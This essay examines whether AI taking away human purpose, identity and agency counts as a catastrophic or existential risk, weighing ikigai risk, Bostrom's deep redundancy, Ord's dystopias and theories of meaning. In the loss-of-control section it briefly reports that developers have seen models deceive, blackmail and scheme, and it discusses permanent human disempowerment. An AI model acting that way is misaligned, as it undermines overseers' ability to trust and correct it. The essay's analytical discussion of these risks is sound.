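# Loss of human purpose and identity from AI: is it a catastrophic risk?

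## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some philosophers, computer scientists and technology executives expect the harms of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to include a loss of human purpose and identity. Advanced AI here means systems that can do most of what people do, at least as well as people. In the scenario they describe, AI systems follow instructions, nobody uses them to start a war or spread a disease, and there is enough food, housing and medicine for everyone. Yet most people find little that seems worth doing, become less sure who they are, and leave more and more of the decisions about their lives to software. Some writers count this future among the catastrophic risks of AI, alongside engineered pandemics and machines that escape human control. Others expect a hard adjustment, and some see nothing to regret.

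### Purpose, identity, agency and income

In this debate, "purpose" often refers to several different things. Purpose in the strict sense means having aims that give a person reason to act and that the person thinks are worth the effort. For example, a retired teacher might answer letters for her town's history society. People write to ask who lived in their house in 1910, and she looks up the answer in the archive. Once people can ask an AI system with access to the archive, they stop writing to her. She can still go and read there, but she no longer has the aim that gave her a reason to go.

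Identity is a person's or group's understanding of who they are, including their roles, their skills and what they think sets humans apart. A man whose family has always asked him to write the wedding speeches may have a full life and plenty of aims, and still feel less sure of his role when a chatbot writes his nephew a funnier one in ten seconds.

Agency is the ability to form one's own judgements and act on them with real effect. A mother who asks an AI assistant how to answer each angry message from her teenage son, and sends whatever it suggests, has given up a little of her agency, even if the advice is good. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an extreme case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines AI systems that watch a person's every move and dictate what to do and say. The person would get a "good"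 life, he writes, without freedom or any pride of accomplishment.

These losses can occur separately. The mother still has a purpose in bringing up her son, and the retired teacher still makes all her own decisions. A study showing that people follow bad advice from chatbots would therefore be evidence about agency but very weak evidence about purpose.

Losing an income is different from losing purpose or identity, though a person who loses a job often loses all three at once. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes concluded that most of the rich people of his day who had no duties or ties had "failed disastrously" at the problem of how to occupy themselves. The remedies also differ. Amodei suggests that very wealthy companies might go on paying employees long after they stop producing economic value. That would cover the rent, but it would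 not help the teacher, who was never paid by the history society. Using the misery of unemployed people as evidence about purpose therefore requires first working out how much of that misery is about money.

### Loss of control and misuse

To call the loss of purpose catastrophic is to rank it against two dangers that get far more attention.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey chapter for an AI safety textbook, trace it to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, even though they meant well. In mild cases, the system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Misalignment becomes loss of control when the system is so capable that nobody can switch it off or correct it. Amodei rejects the argument that this is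 inevitable, or even probable, but still treats it as a real danger, partly because developers have already seen their own models deceive, blackmail and scheme.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The system itself may work exactly as its designers intended. Grey and Segerie give biological weapons and malware as examples, and they worry that one determined person with AI help could do what used to take a team of experts. Amodei separates misuse by terrorists and other small groups who want to destroy things from misuse by governments or companies that want to seize power.

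People could lose their sense of purpose through a long series of purchases of AI products, each of which satisfied the customer, without a rogue system or anyone acting maliciously. Grey and Segerie call harms of this general kind "systemic risks", which grow out of the way AI spreads through an economy and a society without anyone intending the result. This makes them hard to assess. Unlike a biological attack, a population's loss of purpose would have no specific date or death toll.

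### From Keynes to ikigai risk

The worry predates computers. During the Depression, Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over. He welcomed this, but thought evolution had fitted human beings, with all their impulses and instincts, for that struggle, so ending it would take away mankind's "traditional purpose". He asked whether to expect a general "nervous breakdown", and believed he could already see the first cases among the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, whose wealth had relieved them of their old tasks and who could find nothing more amusing to do. He thought that for a long time to come everybody would need some work to be contented, and proposed sharing out what was left in three-hour shifts. But he expected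 people to learn the art of leisure with practice, and the change to come "gradually, not as a catastrophe".

Keynes's hundred years are nearly up, and the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. According to *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a Project Syndicate commentary on his essay, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the productivity gains since then went to the well-off. The failed forecast is a fair reason to doubt anyone who predicts the end of work, but it is not evidence about the nervous breakdown, because Keynes expected that only if the leisure came.

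Keynes thought the problem was one of habit, but the political theorist Hannah Arendt thought it was cultural. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she argued that the modern age had glorified labour until everyone became a labourer, and even presidents and prime ministers thought of their offices as jobs. Automation was about to free people from labour just when they had forgotten the higher activities that would make the freedom worth having, and no political or spiritual class remained from which they could relearn them. She called the prospect "a society of laborers without labor" and added that surely nothing could be worse. On her account, much of the damage happens before automation, which only exposes it. If she is right, practice at leisure will not be enough, because people will know few activities worth practising.

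Keynes and Arendt were both writing about purpose. The worry about identity goes back to Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher and Arendt's former husband, whose 1956 book was first published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Its central idea is a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for, and Anders's chief example was the hydrogen bomb. He named the gap after Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire, and called one of its effects "Promethean shame". Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026) explains this as the shame people feel about the limits of their own bodies when they encounter machines and machine-made goods. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) describes it as shame at having been born rather than manufactured like the things people admire. Anders thought the shame was strongest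 when someone first saw a working computer, and that such a person was unlikely to feel proud of what humans had built.

Dawsey admires the book but complains that Anders treats the shame as a universal human condition and says little about who owns the machines and who profits from them. A factory worker and a factory owner may not feel the same way about a new robot. The same complaint applies to much of the later writing on AI.

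The modern version of the claim is called ikigai risk, or i-risk, after a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. Ziesche and Yampolskiy coined the term in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* for undesirable scenarios that deprive humans, and potentially other minds, of "the pursuit of their individual ikigai". Researchers already spoke of existential risks (x-risks), which Ziesche and Yampolskiy equate with extinction, and of suffering risks (s-risks), in which people survive but suffer severely and without pause. Neither category covered a comfortable but aimless future, so they added a third. Ziesche justified the new term on Ikigai Podcast's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche* by saying that people who survive without suffering still lack something if their lives have no purpose.

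*Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, a later paper by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, describes AI systems taking over, far more efficiently, the activities that people had treated as their ikigai, or reason to live. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect paid creative work to suffer badly, including novels, film scripts, fashion design and photography. People could still do these things in their spare time, but they think this would be frustrating when an AI system could do much better work in a fraction of the time. Work is only one of the five sources of ikigai they list. The others are play and company, learning, teaching, and things worth doing for their own sake, such as taking a walk or looking after a pet, which AI's superior creative work would not obviously spoil.

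Their definition is too loose for assessing risk. It refers to "(a high number of)" people without giving a figure. It also sets no minimum duration, so a bad decade and a permanent condition would both qualify, whereas extinction is always permanent. They acknowledge that some people never find an ikigai and that others find one but are too busy to pursue it, and nobody has established how many people are already in either position. As signs of the loss, they suggest suicide rates, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, people who withdraw almost entirely from social life. All of these have many other causes, so a rise in any of them would be hard to attribute to AI.

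The word *ikigai* is itself ambiguous. Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish *ikigai taishō*, the activities that make a life feel worth living, from *ikigai kan*, the feeling that results. They define i-risk in terms of the pursuit of ikigai, which seems to mean the activities. But the one established measure they discuss, the ikigai-9 scale, is by their own account about the feeling. Its nine statements include "I often feel that I'm happy" and "I feel that I am contributing to someone or to society". If people felt that they were contributing when they were not, a society could keep the feeling and lose the activities. That would seem to be a disaster under the definition, yet people in that society would get the highest score on the scale.

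### How the claim reached AI developers

Most accounts of AI danger still give ikigai risk little attention. Grey and Segerie give it one paragraph, labelled an optional note. But people who build AI systems now write about the underlying worry. Amodei sorts the risks of powerful AI into five groups: systems that act on aims of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and "indirect effects". He gives three examples of indirect effects, which are rapid advances in biology, unhealthy changes to daily life (such as addiction to AI companions), and human purpose.

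Amodei introduces the fifth group, which includes purpose, by supposing that people have dealt with everything in the first four and asking what could still go wrong. Purpose's place in the order therefore doesn't necessarily show how much he thinks it matters, though he gives it only one short paragraph. He proposes better data, philanthropy and progressive taxation to address job losses, but for purpose he offers no similar list. He thinks people can find purpose without being the best at anything, calls the change "a transition society has to make", and hopes that AI itself will help with it.

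The question has become less remote even since he wrote, because AI can already do a good deal of the work from which people take their sense of purpose, though for the most part people are still doing it. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. By May METR put an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, the most its tests can reliably measure. Amodei also wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code, and the company's *When AI builds itself* put the share for May at over 80%. Use elsewhere is growing more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August, reported that the share of US firms using AI rose from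 18% to 22% in eight months. The effect on jobs is smaller still. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he agreed in January that it was probably not displacing workers yet. In their August 2026 update, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

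There are roughly four views of how bad the loss would be. Ziesche and Yampolskiy, among others, consider it catastrophic because a humanity that survived in comfort with nothing to live for would have lost something on the scale of the other great disasters. A more moderate view is that it would seriously harm a great many people but fall well short of mass death or permanent ruin. Keynes and Amodei treat it as a problem of transition, which would be painful and could be handled badly, but which people can come through. A fourth view is that there would be no loss, because most jobs were never anybody's reason for living; Keynes quotes the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever" in heaven.

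## Which harms count as catastrophic

Suppose that in 2060 half the world's people live in comfort and good health but find nothing to do that seems worth the effort, and nobody has died as a result. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the definition, and there is no agreed one. Laws and company safety policies set their own thresholds, but people debating the loss of purpose have mostly borrowed their terms from philosophers and safety researchers, many of whom began by thinking about extinction. The 2060 case easily meets some of their definitions, but it meets others only if someone shows that it would be permanent.

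### Counting the people affected

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population over a wide area and humanity could still eventually recover. In a population of some eight billion, that is about 800 million people. The 2060 case involves five times that many.

The difficulty is that "affects" can include harms short of death. The historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. But the AI examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, neither of which has to kill anyone. If such harms count, the number of people affected isn't enough to show that a harm is catastrophic. Short sight, for example, affects well over a tenth of the world's population but isn't generally considered a catastrophe.

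So the threshold must also include severity. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that classifies harms by scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person, through a locality and the whole world, to almost all future generations. Severity has three grades: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin a person's quality of life, while a crushing one means death or a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life.

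The scope of the 2060 case is global, but its severity is much harder to grade. The retired teacher who no longer gets letters for the history society has suffered an endurable loss if she still has friends and a garden. Someone to whom nothing seems worth doing may have suffered a crushing one, even if they have plenty to eat. Anyone who claims that AI would take away the purpose of billions of people therefore needs to say roughly how many of them would be like the teacher, because a billion endurable losses would be a very large harm but a different one from a billion crushing losses.

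### Losing humanity's potential

Philosophers who write about existential risk usually care less about how many people a disaster affects than about whether humanity could ever recover. Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

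Bostrom divided such catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defines as having close to the most productive power and control over nature that is feasible. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

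A future in which people have very capable machines and live comfortably but without purpose would count as a flawed realisation, if it belongs anywhere on the list. To qualify, it would have to be both far worse than it could have been and beyond repair. The 2060 case as described might meet the first condition, but the description includes no information about whether the situation could be repaired.

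In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a collapse of civilisation from which nobody could rebuild, or a civilisation that survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could recover from them. A century of worldwide aimlessness followed by a recovery would therefore not be an existential catastrophe under his definition, though it could still count as catastrophic under Grey and Segerie's.

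Ord sorts permanent dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. In an enforced dystopia, only some people want it, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it, but nobody can escape it alone. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias illustrates this with blogger Scott Alexander's imaginary society, where everyone must take strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anybody who breaks the rules. The system survives because the citizens, who all hate it, have no way to abandon it together. In a desired dystopia, most people are happy with it.

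A loss of purpose could be undesired or desired. An amateur orchestra might fold because each player stays home once enough others do, although all of them would rather be playing. If the same thing happened to most shared activities, the result would be undesired, and better coordination might prevent it. But the players might instead prefer the music that AI makes for them and never miss the rehearsals, in which case the outcome would be desired, though it might still be a dystopia.

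The forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes three examples of desired dystopias from *The Precipice*: worlds that never recognise some major injustice, worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which people replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. The post points out that nobody living in a desired dystopia might recognise it as a catastrophe. People who fear a loss of purpose can therefore argue that a population's contentment doesn't show that it has avoided catastrophe.

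It also makes their claim hard to refute, because misery in 2060 would confirm it but contentment would not count against it. Ord's examples avoid this problem because each has a fault that doesn't depend on what the inhabitants think. The injustice has victims, the religion rules out correction, and the machines have no experiences. Someone who calls a contented but aimless world a dystopia has to name a fault of the same kind.

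What counts as a fault depends on one's moral theory. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible total happiness. According to the EA Forum entry, they might have to call it a dystopia if everyone forever had the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because far more happiness was attainable. They could call the 2060 case an existential catastrophe for the same reason, but they would have to say the same of a 2060 in which everyone had plenty of purpose and the same amount of happiness. If the aimless people were as happy as anyone could be, these utilitarians would find nothing wrong. Purpose affects the verdict only for someone who thinks it has value beyond the happiness it brings, or that people cannot be very happy without it.

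Another forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that "existential catastrophe" includes a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads across the universe. Its author favours ethical views that would count this as an enormous loss, but still objects to building them into the terminology. The same objection applies to loss of purpose. If a happy, busy civilisation that stays on Earth can count as a catastrophe, then showing that an aimless one also counts does little to distinguish it from the happy one.

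Whether a loss of purpose counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on how we measure the loss. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. The choice hardly matters for extinction, because extinction eliminates both.

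Suppose a future in which people regain their purpose is worth 100 units, and one in which they never do is worth 10. In 2060 the workshops, libraries and football pitches are still there, and nothing prevents people from going back to them. The best future within reach is still worth 100, so humanity has kept its potential. But people have become so used to doing nothing that there is only a 1% chance they will ever go back. The expected value is therefore 10.9 (1% of 100 plus 99% of 10), nearly nine tenths less than the value of the best future, even though people could still reach it.

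Greaves also discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by what one could expect at the time. If people did recover, which had a 1% chance, 2060 would look in hindsight like a long, bad period, even though most of humanity's expected value had been lost while it lasted.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The word "catastrophe" suggests something sudden, and Ord uses it for "a single decisive event". He excludes combinations of events that are bad only together. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out a way AI could ruin humanity's future. Her decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or irreversible decline. The standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions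 build up and interact, weakening markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in each other until a fairly modest shock sets off a chain of failures and civilisation collapses permanently.

Loss of purpose is gradual, as the accumulative hypothesis requires, but it fits the hypothesis imperfectly. The social risks that Kasirzadeh expects to accumulate include manipulation, disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and economic harm, but she doesn't mention purpose. More importantly, her hypothesis ends in a collapse, whereas in the 2060 case the trains run, the hospitals are excellent, and there is no triggering event.

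Loss of purpose could still help weaken a society before it collapses. People who feel useless might stop voting or volunteering, and might be slow to help when the power fails. The collapse would then be the catastrophe, and the loss of purpose one of its causes. Defending this claim would require evidence that societies of aimless people cope worse with shocks. Surveys of how people feel about their lives would not be enough. It would also help to know how much weakening is too much. Kasirzadeh suggests looking at historical precedents and expert opinion, among other things, but leaves setting thresholds to other work.

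A slow catastrophe does not need to end in collapse, however. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that the term can also apply to slow-moving losses. It quotes Ord, whose main concern about climate change is what people's actions now could do to later centuries, rather than that humanity would end in this one. The decisive moment can therefore pass unnoticed, long before the harm arrives. For the loss of purpose, that moment might come when the last people who remember running their own institutions die and the young see no reason to learn how. This is a guess, and such a moment would be difficult to identify in advance.

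Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* also draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction. She suspects that many people who debate AI safety think too narrowly about how an existential threat can arise. That is a good reason to consider slower routes to disaster, but it does not lower the standard of evidence for any of them.

### Low agency and its permanent loss

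*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes bad outcomes from permanent ones more carefully than most writers do. Its three existential endpoints are human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it, which could happen even while people remain healthy, numerous and rich.

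Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to describe this. H is how much effective agency humanity has at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. Q is the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss of agency, given that a hazardous process involving AI is under way, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. They offer H only as shorthand and do not propose a way to measure it, but two invented cases show why they keep it separate from Q.

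In one country, AI systems make nearly all the important decisions in government and business, so H is only 0.2. But elections still decide who sets the systems' aims, and enough people know how to run things without them, so Q is 0.9. In another country, people still make most decisions themselves, and H is 0.7. Each year, though, parliament passes a law that makes some part of the handover irreversible, and Q has fallen to 0.4. A visitor who asked people how much say they had in their lives would be more worried about the first country. Yet the chance of a permanent loss there is 10%, and in the second country it is 60%. (Both are stand-ins for humanity as a whole, since a country might get help from outside.)

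A low Q would mean that recovery is unlikely, but it could still happen, so a low Q would not show that the loss had already become permanent. A failure to recover by a particular date would not show this either. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe one gradual route to disempowerment, in which people transfer important decisions to AI, their meaningful agency declines, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. A study showing that office workers accept whatever a chatbot recommends would be evidence for the early steps but would provide very little for the later ones. People already delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and accountants, and they can reverse some of that delegation, for example by changing doctors.

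An existential outcome can happen with or without a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. The probability of the first case is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that an existential outcome follows. A gradual and permanent loss of agency would belong to the second case. Anyone who asks only how likely humanity is to recover from an AI disaster is treating the probability of the second case as zero.

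But agency is different from purpose, and loss of purpose is not one of the listed endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of humanity by its biological survival, the capacity of its civilisation and its agency. People in firm control of their governments and machines could do well on all three and still have no idea what to do with their lives. People could also find plenty of purpose in gardening while being permanently disempowered, with no influence over the machines that feed them. On this classification, a loss of purpose is existential only if it leads to one of the listed endpoints, for instance because people who see no point in anything stop governing themselves. Under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, one could instead argue that a permanent loss of purpose would itself destroy most of humanity's potential.

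Either argument would have to meet Sienicki and Sienicki's standard for any proposed route to catastrophe. It should name the harm, explain how it would spread, specify the endpoint, and identify the barriers that would have to fail and anything that might preserve or restore what people had lost. Loss of purpose meets the first two requirements reasonably well. The harm is easy to describe, and it could spread as AI becomes cheaper and people stop needing each other's help, as they stopped needing the retired teacher's.

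The endpoint is often missing. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition of ikigai risk, for example, sets no minimum duration. The barriers are also a weak point. Families, schools, religions and sports clubs all give people things to do that do not depend on being better than a machine, and an argument for catastrophe has to explain why nearly all of them would fail everywhere. Restoration is the hardest part, because bored people, unlike the dead, can take up new interests. Whether they would is the main thing to establish before calling the loss permanent.

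### How wide the definition should be

There is a good case for a wide definition. If billions of people spent their whole lives with nothing they thought worth doing, a recovery a century later would come too late for them. A definition that required deaths or permanent harm would exclude this loss, which seems odd given its scale.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that how researchers define a field influences what they read, who receives funding and which experts politicians consult. They object to the habit of defining AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, which pushes work on bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins. Their definition would cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including research on what they call autonomy harms, in which users rely too heavily on AI models.

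The case against a wide definition is that it would include too much. If any serious harm to a tenth of humanity is a catastrophe, then loneliness and dull jobs may well be catastrophes already, and the word does little to help a government decide what to fund first. A wide definition also groups harms that need different responses. As Grey and Segerie point out, humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so only measures taken beforehand are useful. With a recoverable loss of purpose, people could try shorter working weeks or new kinds of schooling and keep what helped. Such a loss could still be very painful, and delay would do harm, but people could try again if their first attempt failed.

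Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument does not require a wide definition of "catastrophic". They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, so a harm should be considered whether or not anyone calls it a catastrophe. This seems better than widening the definition. "Existential" can keep its strict sense of a permanent and drastic loss, and "catastrophic" can mean severe harm on a very large scale from which humanity could recover, without implying that lesser harms can be ignored. Loss of purpose then has to be judged against each definition separately, and it could be catastrophic without being existential.

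An argument about catastrophic harm fails if it changes the definition of "catastrophic" partway through. For example, a campaigner might have a reliable survey in which a fifth of the world's adults report that AI has taken away their main purpose in life. That is more than a tenth, so she can fairly call the loss catastrophic if it is also severe. She then adds that catastrophic risks from AI deserve the same urgency as an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone, because humanity could never recover. That reasoning requires a narrower definition, which counts only permanent losses, and her survey doesn't show that this loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a similar move from the plausible claim that AI could do serious harm to the much stronger claim that it could permanently ruin humanity's future.

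Her opponents can make the same mistake in reverse. They may show that a loss of purpose would kill nobody and that people could recover from it, correctly conclude that it is not an existential risk, and then give it no further attention. Mass unemployment is not an existential risk either, but a sensible government would still address it.

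## Purpose when machines do all useful work

Most fears about a loss of purpose rest on an argument about usefulness. Philosophers and essayists put it in different ways, but its steps are roughly these:

1. People have purpose only if they have something to do that matters.
2. What they do matters only if it meets a need or achieves something of value.
3. AI will be able to meet every need, and achieve everything of value, better than people can.
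4. If a machine can do something better, a person who does it anyway meets no need and achieves nothing.
5. So nothing people do will matter, and they will have no purpose.

The conclusion does not follow without the fourth step, which people tend to leave out. If your neighbour drives you to hospital, she has met a need, even if an ambulance would have been faster. Her help would be pointless only if the ambulance was already waiting at your door. So AI would make human help pointless only if it were better than people at everything and also cheap and available whenever somebody might otherwise have helped.

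Suppose machines take over the job of a nurse who has spent twenty years on a stroke ward. They detect a second stroke sooner than she did, lift patients without hurting them, and are never curt, even at four in the morning. The hospital still pays her full salary, so she has lost no income. What she has lost depends on what makes a life meaningful, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What makes a life meaningful

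Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, describe meaning in life as something good for its own sake that a life can have more or less of. It differs from looking after oneself and from doing what morality requires. The usual examples include raising children wisely, advancing science, volunteering for a charity and making art. Meaning often comes with purpose, but a man who devotes his life to building a perpetual motion machine has a strong purpose even though his life may have very little meaning.

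On a subjective theory, a life is meaningful if the person living it experiences it as meaningful, so activities don't have to be useful to matter. The nurse loses nothing if she joins a choir and it comes to mean as much to her as the ward did. If she still misses the ward, anything that changed her feelings would repair that loss, including a drug. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character called Peer has rewired his own mind to love carving chair legs, and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. A subjectivist has to accept that Peer's life is full of meaning. Anyone who thinks his life has gone wrong has to judge it by a standard other than his own feelings.

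Objective theories supply such a standard, which philosophers often sum up as "the True, the Good and the Beautiful". The theories differ on what a person has to do to meet it. The argument from usefulness is strongest if meaning comes from the good results a person brings about. On that view, the nurse's working life was meaningful because she helped her patients recover, and they now recover faster without her. Her choir also adds nothing to the world's music that a machine couldn't have supplied.

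Other objective theories put more weight on a person's intentions, and the nurse can still visit the ward and care about the patients. Nyholm and Rüther also describe a proposal by Rüther and Sebastian Knell to count receptive activities as sources of meaning, in a modern version of Aristotle's ideal of the contemplative life. On this view, someone who spent years getting to know Bach's cantatas would have a more meaningful life for it, even without contributing to the music.

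The philosopher Susan Wolf combines the subjective and objective approaches. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) explains her theory that a person has a meaningful life if she is passionate about what she does and it is also valuable from a wider point of view. Peer meets only the first condition, while a surgeon who saves lives but finds every operation tedious meets only the second. AI could therefore make the nurse's life less meaningful by taking the valuable activity away, or by reducing her job to following a machine's instructions until she no longer cared about it.

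The choir probably passes both of Wolf's tests, provided that singing well with other people is valuable in itself. Her theory supports the pessimistic conclusion only if nothing is valuable unless it is useful. That is hard to believe, because useful things are valuable for helping us do things that are valuable in themselves. The nurse's work mattered because it gave people back the ability to walk by the sea, argue with their brothers and sing in choirs. If none of that is worth doing, it is unclear why anyone should have wanted her help.

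### Losing jobs and losing the point of effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that AI goes as well as possible. In this scenario, people build superintelligence safely, use it wisely, and reach what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He then asks what people would live for.

According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks losing all jobs would be a relatively superficial problem, which he calls shallow redundancy. A culture of leisure could solve it if people learned to take more interest in nature, sport, food, art and conversation. This is close to the art of living that Keynes hoped for.

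Most of Bostrom's book is about deep redundancy, which would affect free time as well as work. People now run to stay fit and take evening classes to learn Italian. Bostrom imagines microscopic robots that could condition a person's body during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that could add a skill without any study. People could still run or take classes, but they wouldn't need to do so to get fit or learn Italian.

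Even raising children might become redundant. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, and that you would then be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the parenting yourself. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, is not convinced. Much of what parents do meets quite small needs, and he thinks the value of helping each other might well outweigh the disadvantage of doing it worse than a robot could. Bostrom makes an exception for a child's drawing, which the parents want because their child drew it. A child might likewise want a clumsy bedtime story because her father is the one telling it.

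Bostrom also worries about the loss of structure. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he compared life's necessities, such as having to pay the rent and brush one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they hold a life in shape. He wondered whether people without such constraints would become "contented pleasure blobs". This problem is separate from redundancy, since someone with plenty of worthwhile things to do might still never do them if nothing bad happens when they don't.

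He is still optimistic. He begins his defence with pleasure, which he thinks might be the most important thing. He adds rich experience, such as contemplating great beauty or understanding difficult truths. Neither requires anyone to be useful. But a life of only pleasure and contemplation leaves people with little to do, so he also proposes artificial purpose, which people create by choosing a goal. If the goal includes doing the task themselves, no machine can achieve it for them. A golfer's goal, for example, is to get the ball into eighteen holes using only a golf club. A robot could put it there much faster, but then the golfer wouldn't have done what she set out to do.

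Some people will feel that goals like this are fake, because nobody needs the ball in the hole. Bostrom replies that other people can provide more natural goals. If you care about your friend's wishes, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, you have a real reason to do it and can't delegate it. He admits that this simple case sounds a little contrived, but thinks subtler versions are common. For instance, a community that wants to keep up a religious tradition would not be keeping it up if robots performed the rituals. Similarly, only the groom's uncle can write a wedding speech that comes from him, even if a chatbot can write a funnier one.

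These purposes last only as long as other people want them. If the nephew just wants the guests to laugh, the uncle loses his role. The same happened to the retired teacher, whose correspondents didn't mind who answered their letters. Some of the nurse's former patients might like her to sit with them, which would give her a real purpose, though a smaller one than keeping them alive. Bostrom is unsure how people will choose. He expects AI companions to become very compelling, and wonders whether a generation that grew up with them would see anything wrong with preferring them to people.

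He also suggests that people may be overlooking many of the reasons they would have to act. He thinks urgent needs hide what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, much as the sun's brightness hides the stars by day. Once the urgent needs were gone, it would make sense to care more about these values. This may be true, but he says the values are still more or less obscure to us, so the hope can't do much to reassure anyone now.

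Whether all this would make life meaningful depends on the theory of meaning. Hammerton explains that it would not on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires people to orient themselves towards the good in a way that actually produces value. In deep utopia, machines would produce all the value. Bostrom asks why being a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good wouldn't be enough, and develops a theory on which it could be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty.

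### Bad jobs, lost achievements and games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that work, by which he means activity that people do for pay, is bad for most people most of the time. This contradicts the assumption, made by anyone who mourns the end of work, that work was good for people. In a related chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he grants that many people find their jobs fulfilling, and he doesn't want to call them deluded. He objects to the system in which they work, because employers have arbitrary power over their staff, jobs are becoming less secure and pay less equal, and work takes up more and more of people's time and thoughts. He expects technology to make all of this worse.

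*The Case Against Work*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a collective action problem in which workers and employers each act rationally but together produce an arrangement that is bad for most workers. For example, someone who answers emails at midnight looks keener than her colleagues, but once they all do it, none of them stands out and they all have less free time.

Even so, people would be better off without work only if they had an income and something better to do. Danaher assumes a basic income or something like it, which would free them to live as they like. But he sees a paradox, because automation powerful enough to free people from jobs they hate would probably also take over scientific research and the relief of suffering, which are among the things they would most like to do with their freedom.

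Danaher and Nyholm have studied one thing people would lose, the chance to achieve something. They think the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort and time it took, and how freely the person chose to do it. An "achievement gap" appears when automation leaves people with work in which they can no longer achieve much.

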